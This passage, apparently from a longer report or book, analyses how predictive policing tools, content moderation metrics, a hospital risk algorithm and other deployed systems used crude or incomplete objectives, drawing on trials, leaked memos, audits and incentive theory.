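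PredPol avoided part of this problem by not predicting drug crime. Its spokesman told Mic, for *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it did so because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The company had recognised that some police records are a poor proxy for crime, which is the kind of foresight Pinker and LeCun expect from competent developers.

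In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum replied that drug crime was only an example. Reports of other crimes also vary between neighbourhoods, because some residents trust the police more than others do. This uneven reporting distorts the predictions from the start, but it is a different and probably weaker problem than a runaway loop, which also requires the patrols to generate new records. The Oakland study shows what the algorithm would do with drug data, but provides much less evidence of how far it went wrong with burglaries.

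### What the field trials found

PredPol outperformed crime analysts in a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, the algorithm and an analyst each produced a map of predicted hot spots. Officers received one of the two at random and did not know that there were two kinds. Over 510 days, the algorithm's hot spots contained 4.2% of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars on the days when officers used them, compared with 2.2% for the analysts' hot spots.

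Mohler and colleagues also reported that patrols in the algorithm's boxes reduced crime by 7.4%, or 4.3 crimes a week in each division, while patrols in the analysts' boxes had no significant effect. This finding is less secure because it comes from comparing days when officers spent more time in the boxes with days when they spent less, and nobody assigned that time at random. Officers went to the boxes when they had no calls to answer, so they may have had more time to spend there on days with less crime.

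Comparing the two maps directly avoids this problem, and the difference almost disappears. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 crimes on the 62 days with the algorithm's map and 347 on the 62 days with the analyst's. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In a later paper, Brantingham and Mohler accepted that the trial could not establish that the algorithm had reduced crime more than the analysts had.

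Of the trial's seven authors, two co-founded PredPol, three advised it, and two worked for the police forces in the study. They disclosed the company roles, and CEBCP's *Micro Places*, an entry in a university database of policing research, rates the trial as very rigorous and the method as effective. The random choice of maps also makes the accuracy result hard to dismiss despite these affiliations. But the trial measured accuracy against recorded crime, so it could not have shown how well the records matched real crime.

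*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) used the same trial to look for racial bias. The proportions of black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when officers used the algorithm's maps and days when they did not. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled when officers used the algorithm's maps, but those boxes also had more recorded crime, and arrests per recorded crime did not rise.

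This eases the concern that the software would worsen existing disparities, but it cannot show whether the arrests were fair in the first place, because the analysts also worked from police records. Arrests are also a narrow measure. By the paper's figures, they make up about 1.6% of Los Angeles police contacts with the public, and the researchers had no data on stops and searches. Brantingham and colleagues limited their conclusion to software that predicts burglary and car crime, and said pessimism might be warranted if police used it to predict arrests or crimes that officers enforce at their discretion.

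RAND, a research organisation with no stake in the software, evaluated a different system in Shreveport, Louisiana. In 2012 the police there randomly assigned three districts to use maps from the department's own statistical model, while three similar districts targeted places where crimes had recently clustered. RAND found no statistical evidence that property crime fell further in the districts that used the model's maps.

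Six districts are too few to detect anything but a large effect, so that result does not show that prediction is useless. The police also never held the planned monthly meetings to agree on tactics, and the hours they spent on the experiment fell by more than 60% from beginning to end. In the two districts that put in the most effort, crime fell 35% relative to the control districts during the first four months. Officers there had also used different tactics, so the map may not have caused the drop.

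The news organisation The Markup (2021) examined PredPol's predictions for dozens of American jurisdictions and found that they fell disproportionately on neighbourhoods with more black, Latino and low-income residents. Burglary may be more common in some of those neighbourhoods, so this pattern alone does not prove the predictions were wrong. In 2023 The Markup checked 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, against crimes later reported to the police, and fewer than 100 (under 0.5%) matched.

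That figure should be compared with the Los Angeles trial, where the algorithm's maps contained roughly 8,700 boxes and 81 crimes occurred inside them, or fewer than one for every hundred boxes. Crime in any one block during any one shift is rare, so nearly all the boxes will contain no crime, even on a map that beats a human analyst's. The more useful lesson from Plainfield is that a box on the map gives an officer very little reason to suspect the people inside it. A police captain there also told the reporters that his department had hardly used the software.

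### What Chicago's list changed

In late 2013, a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old black man on Chicago's South Side, and warned him not to commit any more crimes. According to Lum and Isaac, he had no violent record and no recent contact with the police. He was on a list produced by a model built to estimate who might be killed, but the department treated the people on the list as "persons of interest" and warned McDaniel as though he were a likely offender.

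The department's central command let district commanders decide what officers should do with the names, and most commanders told officers to make contact with the people listed. Saunders and colleagues observed 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and 69% did not mention the list.

Saunders and colleagues compared the 426 people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no more or less likely to be shot or killed over the following year, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The study was not a randomised trial, so hidden differences between the groups could explain part of the result. Homicides across the city fell after the list appeared, but the decline had begun months earlier. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to find suspects for unsolved shootings. If officers did use it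 this way, the model's output was affecting the same kind of records it learned from.

The choice of inputs also limited how many lives the list could have saved. Of the 405 people killed in Chicago in the year after its launch, only 16% had an arrest link to an earlier homicide victim. These links were the model's only input, so it could not single out the other 84%.

Fortune (2016) reported that John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, thought the failure had more to do with how police carried out the programme than with the idea of prediction. The department replied, in a statement quoted by Fox News, that the evaluation covered only its earliest model and did not test the quality of the predictions. Both points are fair, but even an accurate list would have needed a plan for protecting the people on it, and the department deployed the list without one.

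### How the programmes ended

Chicago kept developing its models for another three years. By the end, its databases covered more than 300,000 people, according to the ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group. Chicago Sun-Times' *CPD decommissions ‘Strategic Subject List’* (2020) reports that the police department stopped using the list in November 2019. Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) put the federal grants for the work at $3.8 million. According to Community Resource Hub's summary, the office's concerns included that the scores were unreliable, that officers were poorly trained, and that people risked consequences for arrests that had not led to convictions.

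In Los Angeles, campaigners pressed the civilian commission that oversees the police to investigate. In March 2019, its inspector general reported that there was too little reliable data to determine whether PredPol had reduced crime. He also reviewed a separate programme that listed supposed chronic offenders, and found that 44% of the people listed had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The department dropped that programme within weeks but kept PredPol until April 2020, when the police chief ended the contract, citing the cost during the pandemic rather than any fault in the predictions.

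Kent Police in England, which had tested the algorithm alongside Los Angeles, had already stopped using PredPol in 2018. A senior officer said it predicted crime well but that it was harder to show it had reduced crime. Santa Cruz, California, one of the company's first customers, banned predictive policing in 2020. Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and SoundThinking, another police technology company, hired some of its engineers.

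The practice has continued since the company closed. Amnesty International reported in February 2025 that almost three-quarters of British police forces had used some form of crime prediction. That August, the British government announced funding for a national crime map, targeted for 2030, that would use AI to predict where offences are likely. In January 2026 it promised a national centre for AI in policing. One speaker at the National Academies workshop expected that AI tools for predicting crime in particular places could become an integral part of police software.

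Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling them or judging their personality. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment already based on objective facts linked to a crime, and the ban generally does not cover predictions about places. The ban might not have covered Chicago's first list, because the model estimated people's risk of being killed and staff reviewed the names.

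### Who knew, and what a repair would have taken

The developers were competent by ordinary standards. PredPol's founders were university researchers who published their method and submitted it to a randomised trial, which is more than most software companies do. Chicago had federal money, the help of a technical university and one of the country's largest police departments. The software also worked as intended.

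PredPol's developers knew at least part of what their model left out. In 2015 Mohler and colleagues wrote that patrol times and locations "may be important variables to include" in future models. They were thinking mainly of patrols deterring crime, which would reduce the number of crimes recorded in a box, rather than of officers finding more crime. Lum and Isaac publicly described the the second effect in October 2016, and Ensign and colleagues offered a partial correction for it in 2017.

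No ideal objective was available, because there is no complete count of crime by neighbourhood and victim surveys are too coarse to guide a patrol. Police records were convenient, and using them was defensible for burglary and car theft. The Chicago police department's approach is harder to defend, because the department could have decided what help to offer people at risk before it gave their names to district commanders.

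The specification claim fails clearly in Chicago but only partly for PredPol, which had excluded the records most open to bias. The testing claim is poorly supported in both cities. The Los Angeles trial was careful, but it could check the predictions only against recorded crime. Chicago's evaluators published their results more than three years after police began using the list.

The harm is hard to measure, and the best study of arrests found no increase in racial disparities. That uncertainty is a problem for the correction claim, because a department cannot repair a harm that its records do not show. Outside researchers, campaigners and inspectors had to press the issue. Los Angeles and Chicago then ended these programmes without giving them a better objective.

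## What did content moderation metrics measure?

Police in Los Angeles and Chicago had no way to count the crimes their records missed. Social media companies can estimate what they miss by taking a random sample of what people see and having staff check it against the rules. Facebook did this, and its employees also estimated how much hate speech it failed to remove. But the figure that journalists and politicians most often repeated left out everything the company had missed.

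### How a platform can score 96% and miss 95%

Content moderation means finding posts that break a platform's rules and deleting them or showing them to fewer people. The simplest metric is the number of posts removed. It rises when a company gets better at finding hate speech, but also when people post more of it or when software deletes harmless posts more often.

Facebook also publishes a proactive rate, which Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) defines as the number of items the company acted on before a user reported them, divided by all the items it acted on. Suppose people publish 1,000 hateful posts and the platform removes 50, of which its software found 48 before anyone reported them. The proactive rate is 48 ÷ 50, or 96%, although 950 of the posts are still up.

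A platform can even raise this rate by doing a worse job. In the first column below, staff handle users' reports promptly, and in the second they neglect most reports.

| | Staff act on reports | Staff neglect reports |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Removed by software before a report | 48 | 48 |
| Removed after a report | 52 | 2 |
| Proactive rate | 48% | 96% |
| Hateful posts still up | 900 | 950 |

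Meta acknowledges that the proactive rate does not reflect violations the company failed to detect, and that the rate may fall when user reporting improves. *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company made it easier for people in the EU to flag illegal content, which could lower the rate if people use the new option. Greater accuracy can also lower it. Meta's *Integrity and Transparency Reports, Third Quarter 2022* (2022) attributes a fall in hate speech removals on Facebook, from 13.5 million to 10.6 million, to software that had become better at recognising things like jokes between friends, and the proactive rate fell at the same time.

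Prevalence is the share of all views that go to rule-breaking content. If reviewers label a sample of 10,000 views and find five violations, prevalence is 0.05%. Kantor (2020) explained in *Measuring Our Progress Combating Hate Speech* that Facebook counts views because one post may reach a huge audience while another reaches almost nobody. Unlike the proactive rate, prevalence includes violations the company missed.

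The people who review posts also have targets. In 2019 The Verge described a contractor's office in Phoenix where auditors rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions, with a target of 95% accuracy. Such a score measures whether the moderator and auditor apply the rules the same way, so it can be high even when both are wrong. Time limits, where companies set them, reward quick decisions even on posts that need context, such as one that quotes a slur to condemn it. However, Facebook's *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation* (2019) says that outside advisers judged the company's accuracy audits to be well designed, provided they were carried out as described.

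### What Facebook's employees estimated

Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech was 23.6% in late 2017, when the company began reporting the figure. The rate reached about 95% in 2020 and over 97% in 2021.

Internal estimates of how much hate speech the company removed were far lower. Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carries the opening of a Wall Street Journal investigation, cites a mid-2019 note in which a senior engineer estimated that Facebook's automated systems removed posts accounting for 2% of the views of hate speech that broke its rules. He thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10–20% in the short to medium term. In March 2021, another team put the share at 3–5%, and at 0.6% for content that broke the rules on violence and incitement.

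In *Meta in Myanmar, Part III*, Kissane quotes several of the memos, which Haugen disclosed. According to one, the method was the problem. Facebook paid people to label a hundred thousand posts, trained software on the labels, and let the software delete posts automatically at 95% precision, so about 95 of every 100 deletions would be correct. According to the memo, this would never "make much of a dent". Some of the memos give their estimates as a share of hate speech posted, while the Journal gives a share of views, so the figures are rough. But they are compatible with the public ones. If Facebook removed 5% of hate speech and its software found 95% of that 5% first, the software caught 4.75% of the total.

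Few people outside the company understood this. Kissane quotes Fast Company reporting in 2020 that Facebook was removing 95% of hate content "before anyone sees it". Even Zuckerberg misstated the metric. In April 2018 he told a Senate hearing that software flagged 99% of the ISIS and al-Qaeda content "that we take down" before any person saw it. The next day he told a House committee that the software could take down 99% of such content in Facebook's system, which is a share of all such content rather than of the content Facebook removed.

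Handling fewer complaints also accounted for part of the rise in the proactive rate. According to the Journal, in 2019 Facebook cut the time human reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech and made other changes that reduced the number of complaints. This made the software look more successful in the company's public statistics. The second column of the table shows a similar effect.

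### Facebook's reply, and what counts as an objective

Facebook's vice president of integrity, Guy Rosen, responded to the leaks in October 2021 with *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*. Rosen (2021) wrote that the proactive rate "doesn't tell us what we are missing" and that the company judged its work by prevalence, both internally and in public. Prevalence had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to 0.05%. Rosen added that Facebook could also demote posts that it suspected but wasn't confident enough to delete, and that deleting posts on weaker evidence would silence people describing or condemning the hatred they had experienced.

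This is a good reply because it explains how people could see much less hate speech even though the company deleted only a few per cent of it. It also bears on whether this is a case of an underspecified objective, because a statistic is an objective only if a system or a team acts to improve it. The proactive rate misled the public, but publishing a misleading statistic does not change what software deletes. By Kantor's account, Facebook was trying to keep prevalence as low as possible while minimising mistaken removals. That objective takes both kinds of error into account, although the feed worked against the moderation teams by promoting posts for starting arguments.

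Prevalence has gaps too. At 0.05%, a person who sees 200 posts a day would see hate speech about once every ten days, but that is an average. The Anti-Defamation League, a group that campaigns against antisemitism, objected that algorithms can increase exposure for people who are already searching for hate speech. It calculated from Facebook's first published figure, about 0.1%, that hate speech could get as many as 10 billion views a week, Fortune (2020) reported. Prevalence also counts a view of a crude insult the same as a view of a call for murder. It would halve if people viewed twice as much of everything else and the same amount of hate speech.

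The figure also depends on the company's own definition of a violation. Meta paid the accounting firm EY to audit its metrics, and EY found those for late 2021 fairly stated, according to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022). But EY checked the figures against criteria that Meta had specified, so the audit could not show whether the rules were right.

### Was a better method available?

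In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) measured Twitter's enforcement from outside the company, which then gave researchers broad access to its data. They started with all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022. Native speakers labelled a sample of 540,000 tweets in eight languages, using Twitter's definition of hateful conduct. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

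Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter was not clearly more likely to have removed them than ordinary tweets, whereas being a scam raised the chance of removal by 29 percentage points. Tweets that called for violence were no more likely to disappear than other hateful ones. In its last transparency report before Elon Musk bought it, Twitter had presented hate speech as one of the categories it acted on most, but the number of removals was evidently a poor measure of the share removed.

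The researchers then tested whether software could do better. The 3.2% of tweets that the best programs scored as most likely to be hateful contained about half of all hateful tweets. In a million tweets, that means about 1,450 hateful ones among 32,000, so automatically deleting all 32,000 would remove about 21 acceptable tweets for each hateful one. But the scores are useful to human reviewers, who could read those 32,000 tweets instead of searching the whole million.

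In a simulation of this arrangement, the number of moderators Twitter reported having could prevent about a quarter of people's engagement with hateful tweets. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that the problem was Twitter's choice of how much to spend, not technical limits. The estimate assumes that reviewers act soon after a tweet appears, and the study covers only text from a single day. The five months also included Musk's takeover, but excluding accounts he later reinstated did not change the results.

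### When platforms delete too much

A platform can easily remove more hate speech if it is willing to delete harmless posts too. In March 2020 the pandemic sent many human reviewers home, and platforms relied more on software. AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled* reports that Facebook's proactive rate for hate speech rose from 88.8% in the first quarter to 95% in the second. Removals on Instagram, which Facebook owns, rose from about 808,000 to 3.3 million. Rosen credited better detection.

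Appeals normally give some idea of how many of those removals were mistakes, but Facebook could not always offer them. Users could still say they disagreed with a decision, but the company left these disagreements out of its appeal statistics until 2022, according to Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*. A fall in recorded appeals during those two years is therefore very weak evidence about accuracy.

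YouTube said that with fewer reviewers it had to choose between removing too little and removing too much, and that it chose to remove too much. Between April and June 2020 it removed more than 11 million videos, nearly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Uploaders appealed about 325,000 of these removals and won about half the time, compared with about a quarter before. Only 3% of removals were appealed, so the error rate for the rest is unknown, but the software had clearly become less accurate on contested removals. YouTube brought back more human reviewers that autumn.

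From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) required large platforms to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and most other illegal posts within seven days. Systematic failures could bring a fine of up to €50 million, but there was no fine for deleting lawful posts. Critics predicted that platforms would over-block, deleting anything doubtful. In an early example, Twitter blocked the account of the satirical magazine *Titanic* for a parody of a far-right politician.

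The broader evidence suggests that the law did not cause a wave of deletions. In its first six months, Twitter rejected about nine in ten complaints made under the law, and YouTube rejected nearly three in four. Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter removed hateful tweets in German no more often than those in languages without such a law. They suggest this may be because regulators fined companies for faulty reporting and procedures instead of for failing to remove posts. Facebook, for example, paid €2 million for under-reporting complaints. Over-blocking is still possible, because a platform can reject most complaints and wrongly accept many of the rest. Nobody has published a reliable count of lawful German posts that platforms deleted because of the law.

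### Meta's change of direction in 2025

In January 2025 Meta announced that it had been making too many moderation mistakes. It had removed millions of items a day in December 2024, and *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) gives Meta's estimate that one or two in ten of those removals may have been wrong. Meta said it would rely more on users' reports for less serious violations. It also turned off some automated systems and required more confidence before deleting a post. At the same time it ended its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on subjects such as gender, which many people saw as an attempt to please the new Trump administration.

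By the summer, Meta had cut mistaken removals in the United States by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). A company can achieve this by removing less. If 15% of removals are wrong and a company halves its removals, it also halves its mistakes without becoming more accurate. In December 2025 Meta began publishing its precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts it at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram in mid-2026. Going from 85% to 91% would cut mistakes by 40% if the number of removals stayed the same, so much of the US reduction probably came from removing less.

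Precision also leaves out every harmful post that a platform fails to remove, so it needs to be read alongside prevalence. Meta reported that prevalence stayed about the same for most kinds of violation. The clearest exception on Facebook was violent and graphic content, which rose from 0.06–0.07% of views before the change to 0.20–0.21% in mid-2026. Meta attributed the rise to several causes, including its efforts to reduce mistakes, real-world events and changes in how reviewers labelled the samples. The labelling changes make it hard to know how much more of this content people were seeing.

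Prevalence is even less informative about hate speech, because Meta changed the definition. SMEX (2025), a digital rights group, argued that the stable figures probably did not reflect what was happening on Meta's platforms, because the new rules affected how the company assessed violations. Posts that used to break the rules no longer count if they are now allowed, however many people see them.

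To measure the effect independently, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter moderation, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments about 100 members of Congress from the six months before and after the change. Violent threats rose from 1,800 to 7,600 and abusive comments from 24,000 to 78,000, according to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026). eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026) reports Meta's reply that the prevalence of hateful conduct had not increased during 2025. Both statements could be true, because comments about politicians are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook.

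The change in moderation may not have caused all of the increase. A new president took office that January, which would have made politics more heated anyway, and the researchers noted that users were seeing more political content. But a fourfold rise in threats is still large enough to take seriously, and Meta has not published figures on threats to politicians that contradict it.

Meta's software was still wrongly deleting whole accounts in July 2026, and software often handled the appeals too, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*. Meta defines precision as a share of the content it acts on, so the figure gives little idea of how often it wrongly deletes accounts.

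### How certain must a platform be that an advertiser is a fraud?

A platform earns money from the advertisements it is supposed to remove. In November 2025 Reuters described internal Meta documents about scam advertisements. PPC Land's *Meta removes 134 million scam ads in 2025 amid expanding fraud crisis* (2025) repeats the documents' estimates that users saw about 15 billion "higher risk" scam advertisements a day and that advertisements for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of Meta's 2024 revenue.

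According to Reuters, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices instead. Suppose the software correctly estimates a 90% chance of fraud for each of 100 advertisers. About 90 of them are committing fraud, but Meta would ban none of the 100. The higher prices should discourage some of the fraudulent advertisers, but Meta earns more from any who pay.

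Reuters also found that in the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, or about $135 million. Unlike the proactive rate, this kind of limit is part of an objective, because it determines what the team does. The team can reduce fraud only until the cost to Meta reaches the limit, regardless of how much victims are losing.

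Meta disputed this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit, and the 10% estimate was rough and included many legitimate advertisements. After a further Reuters investigation in December, he accused the agency of "misconstruing and misrepresenting the facts". He said Meta's teams had doubled their goal for reducing scams and that users' reports of scam advertisements had fallen by well over 50% in 15 months, according to Reportify's *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*. The fall is encouraging, but people who believe a scam do not report it, at least until they have lost money.

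Meta has since said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. This is another proactive rate, so it does not measure how many scams Meta missed. A more promising step is a target, reported by Mobile Marketing Reads, for identity-verified advertisers to bring in 90% of Meta's advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70%. Checking identities lets Meta act against suspicious advertisers without being 95% sure that they are frauds.

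### A gap the company had already measured

Meta's employees knew roughly how much its moderation was missing. The specification claim is better supported for hate speech than for the news feed. Keeping prevalence low while making few mistakes is a reasonable objective, even if it counts all violations equally, and the metric with the worst omission was mainly for public reporting. The claim is weaker for scam advertising. If Reuters described the revenue limit correctly, managers gave a team an objective that left out the victims' losses while the company had its own estimates of how common the scams were.

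The testing claim depends on a company acting on its measurements. By mid-2019 an engineer had estimated how little hate speech Facebook's systems removed, and that year the company gave its reviewers less time for complaints. It did substantially reduce the prevalence of hate speech by 2021, which supports the correction claim. Meta's later effort to fix mistaken removals may have let through more abuse, but because Meta changed its rules at the same time, its own figures are a poor measure of any increase. Tonneau and colleagues could check Twitter's record only because they had its data from 2022, and they warn that platforms have since given researchers less and less access.

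## Why do competent organisations ship crude objectives?

In several of these cases, including Facebook's feed and PredPol, people inside the organisation knew at least part of what the objective left out. With greater technical skill, these organisations would have learned little they did not already know. They must have shipped crude objectives partly because of how organisations decide what to measure, whom to reward and when to release a product.

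### Rewarding what managers can count

*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a well-known 1975 article, describes organisations that reward one kind of behaviour while hoping for another. One example is an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint, but customers complained about underpayments and rarely about overpayments. Staff also had a target for the share of claims they paid within two days, which discouraged them from writing to doctors to clear up doubts. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

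Kerr blames such results partly on managers' fondness for simple numerical standards and partly on some parts of a job being much easier to see than others. He accepts that simple standards can be effective where the work is highly predictable.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the problem a mathematical form. Suppose an engineer at a social media company spends *m* hours a day raising engagement, which managers can measure, and *u* hours looking for harm, which they cannot. The company pays a fixed wage plus a bonus of α for each measured hour. The engineer chooses *m* and *u* to make α*m* − C(*m*, *u*) as large as possible, where C is the personal cost of the work. The company and the engineer together gain

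B(*m*, *u*) − C(*m*, *u*) − ½*r*σ²α²

where B is the value of the work to the company, σ² is the random error in the measurements, and *r* is how strongly the engineer dislikes unpredictable pay. The bonus that makes this total largest is

α = (value of a little more *m* − *d* × value of a little more *u*) ÷ (1 + *k*)

Here *d* is how much checking the engineer gives up for each extra hour on engagement, and *k* grows with σ² and *r*. If checking is valuable enough, the best bonus is zero or negative, even if managers can measure engagement perfectly.

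In the table below, the product is worth *m* × *u*, so it needs both kinds of work, and each extra hour on engagement displaces half an hour of checking. (The engineer's personal cost is ½(*m*² + *u*²) + ½*mu* − 6(*m* + *u*), which means that the engineer enjoys both tasks up to a point.)

| Bonus, α | Raising engagement, *m* | Checking for harm, *u* | Total hours | Value, *m* × *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
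| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

A small bonus helps, because the engineer works longer and still does a fair amount of checking. Once the bonus exceeds 1.5, raising it further makes the engineer work longer but produce something less valuable. Managers who looked only at engagement would see it rise with every increase in the bonus.

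Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result, using the example of a home renovation. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail. If those qualities are essential and an hour spent on them is as tiring as an hour spent on finishing on time, any bonus for punctuality makes the builder neglect them completely, so a fixed wage is best. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some supporting evidence from the electronics industry, where firms that had trouble measuring each person's sales were more likely to employ their own sales staff instead of using independent agents.

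The fixed wage works only because people do some useful work without being rewarded for it. Kerr calls an employer who benefits from this "only a fortunate bystander". A ranking program has no goodwill, so if its formula gives no points for civility, it will promote civil posts only when they happen to score well on something else.

### Using the data at hand

American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. Developers across the industry trained this software to predict the cost of a patient's care, because insurance records include precise costs but no measure of need.

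*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program and found that black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. The study used records for 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, which automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile. At that threshold, black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

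A developer who tested the software against its own objective would have found almost nothing wrong, because it predicted costs well for both black and white patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But black patients received less care when they were equally ill, so they cost $1,801 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Kusner and Loftus point out that treatment people cannot get is, by definition, cheaper, in an article reprinted with the study in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

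To estimate the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. In the simulation, the black share of patients whom the hospital automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Predicting cost was a reasonable choice in some ways. The programmes exist partly to save money, sicker patients usually do cost more, and the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used programs by how well they predicted cost. But the same records could also be used to predict other outcomes. Obermeyer and colleagues trained one new program to predict cost and another to predict the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the first and 26.7% under the second. The second program's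 highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the first, so it was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients.

The fault was fairly easy to repair once somebody had found it. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* reports that the manufacturer confirmed the result on 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on an objective that combined predicted cost with predicted illness. On one measure, this removed more than four-fifths of the bias. The episode supports the correction claim, but the correction depended on outside researchers who had unusually full access to the program's inputs, scores and objective.

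### Turning a business aim into a variable

The omission arose when someone translated "need" into a number that software could predict, without anyone at the manufacturer having to decide that black patients mattered less. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, observed this kind of translation over six months at a large American e-commerce company, where one of them worked as a data scientist.

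They describe a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp, which sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its manager wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The team first defined a good lead as someone a particular dealer would finance. But few dealers shared records of their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores. CarCorp had these for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges, because the law barred it from getting exact scores without people's consent. Business analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting a loan, so the team redefined a good lead as someone with a score above 500.

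Each step made sense given the data, but the final objective differed from the first in ways that mattered to borrowers. Under the final objective, CarCorp might never have referred people with scores below 500, even to dealers who had lent to such people before. The earlier version would have matched borrowers to dealers' past decisions, so it could instead have repeated any prejudice in those decisions. Passi and Barocas report that the team did not explicitly debate such effects. The objective depended far more on what was available, predictable and affordable than on anyone's ethical views. It harmed nobody, because the company halted the project when the model did little better than chance on people near the threshold.

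More recent interviews suggest that this is common. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues asked 15 data scientists in education and healthcare how they had chosen what to predict. Several had firm cut-offs for predictive performance. One used a threshold of 0.7, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, to decide whether a project should go ahead. The data scientists were more flexible about whether the variable they predicted represented what they wanted, partly because no single number measures that.

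In one case, a team building software to grade essays from one to six adopted the accuracy measure most common in the research literature. The resulting model almost never gave a six, because predicting middling grades was safer. Some students wrote 30 or more versions of an essay trying to get a perfect score that the software would not give. The team noticed and changed the measure.

*Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) tested whether quick feedback makes people favour predictable targets. The 48 participants, who had some training in machine learning, used a tool that built and scored a model for any target they picked. Those who explored freely, or who saw the most predictable targets first, chose targets that the software predicted better but that were less relevant to the stated goal. Those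 who also saw an estimate of relevance chose more relevant targets. Yet all the groups rated their own choices as about equally relevant, so participants who chose less relevant targets did not seem to know it.

The participants were students with at most 15 minutes for the task, and Guo and colleagues caution that experts may resist the temptation better. But AI coding tools now let practitioners try many targets quickly, which makes this kind of drift easier. The remedy in the experiment also took little effort, since it only required putting a rough number on relevance.

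### Short tests, deadlines and competitors

Suppose a change to a feed makes each user spend 2% more time on it, but causes one user in a thousand to leave each week. At the end of a two-week trial, total use is up by 1.8%. After 20 weeks the gain is gone, and after a year total use is about 3% lower. The trial result was accurate, but the trial was too short to show the later decline. Harm to users' health or to politics may take even longer to appear, and may never show up in usage figures.

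Facebook's formula for "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) became less effective even by the company's own standards. According to Metz, the ranking team concluded in early 2019, about a year after the launch, that optimising for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions".

Companies can study slow effects when they have reason to. *Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes experiments at Google that measured how people learn to ignore advertisements after seeing poor ones. Partly as a result, Google halved the amount of advertising on its mobile search pages. Google had good reason to study this slow harm because it threatened the company's own revenue. Good short-term results can also outweigh experts' doubts, as they did when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in 2025, which the next section covers.

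Deadlines leave less time to find a better objective. Facebook's staff had little more than a month to choose the MSI weights, even though Jenna Burrell told Metz that what they wanted to capture was "really hard to reduce to a metric". A late launch is obvious immediately, while harm from a hasty formula may appear a year later and have several possible causes. Kerr's list of common mistakes includes firms hoping for quality but often rewarding "shipping on schedule, even with defects". Once a team has a numerical target, it also has a reason to reject any repair that lowers the number, as Facebook did when it judged changes to reshares by their effect on MSI.

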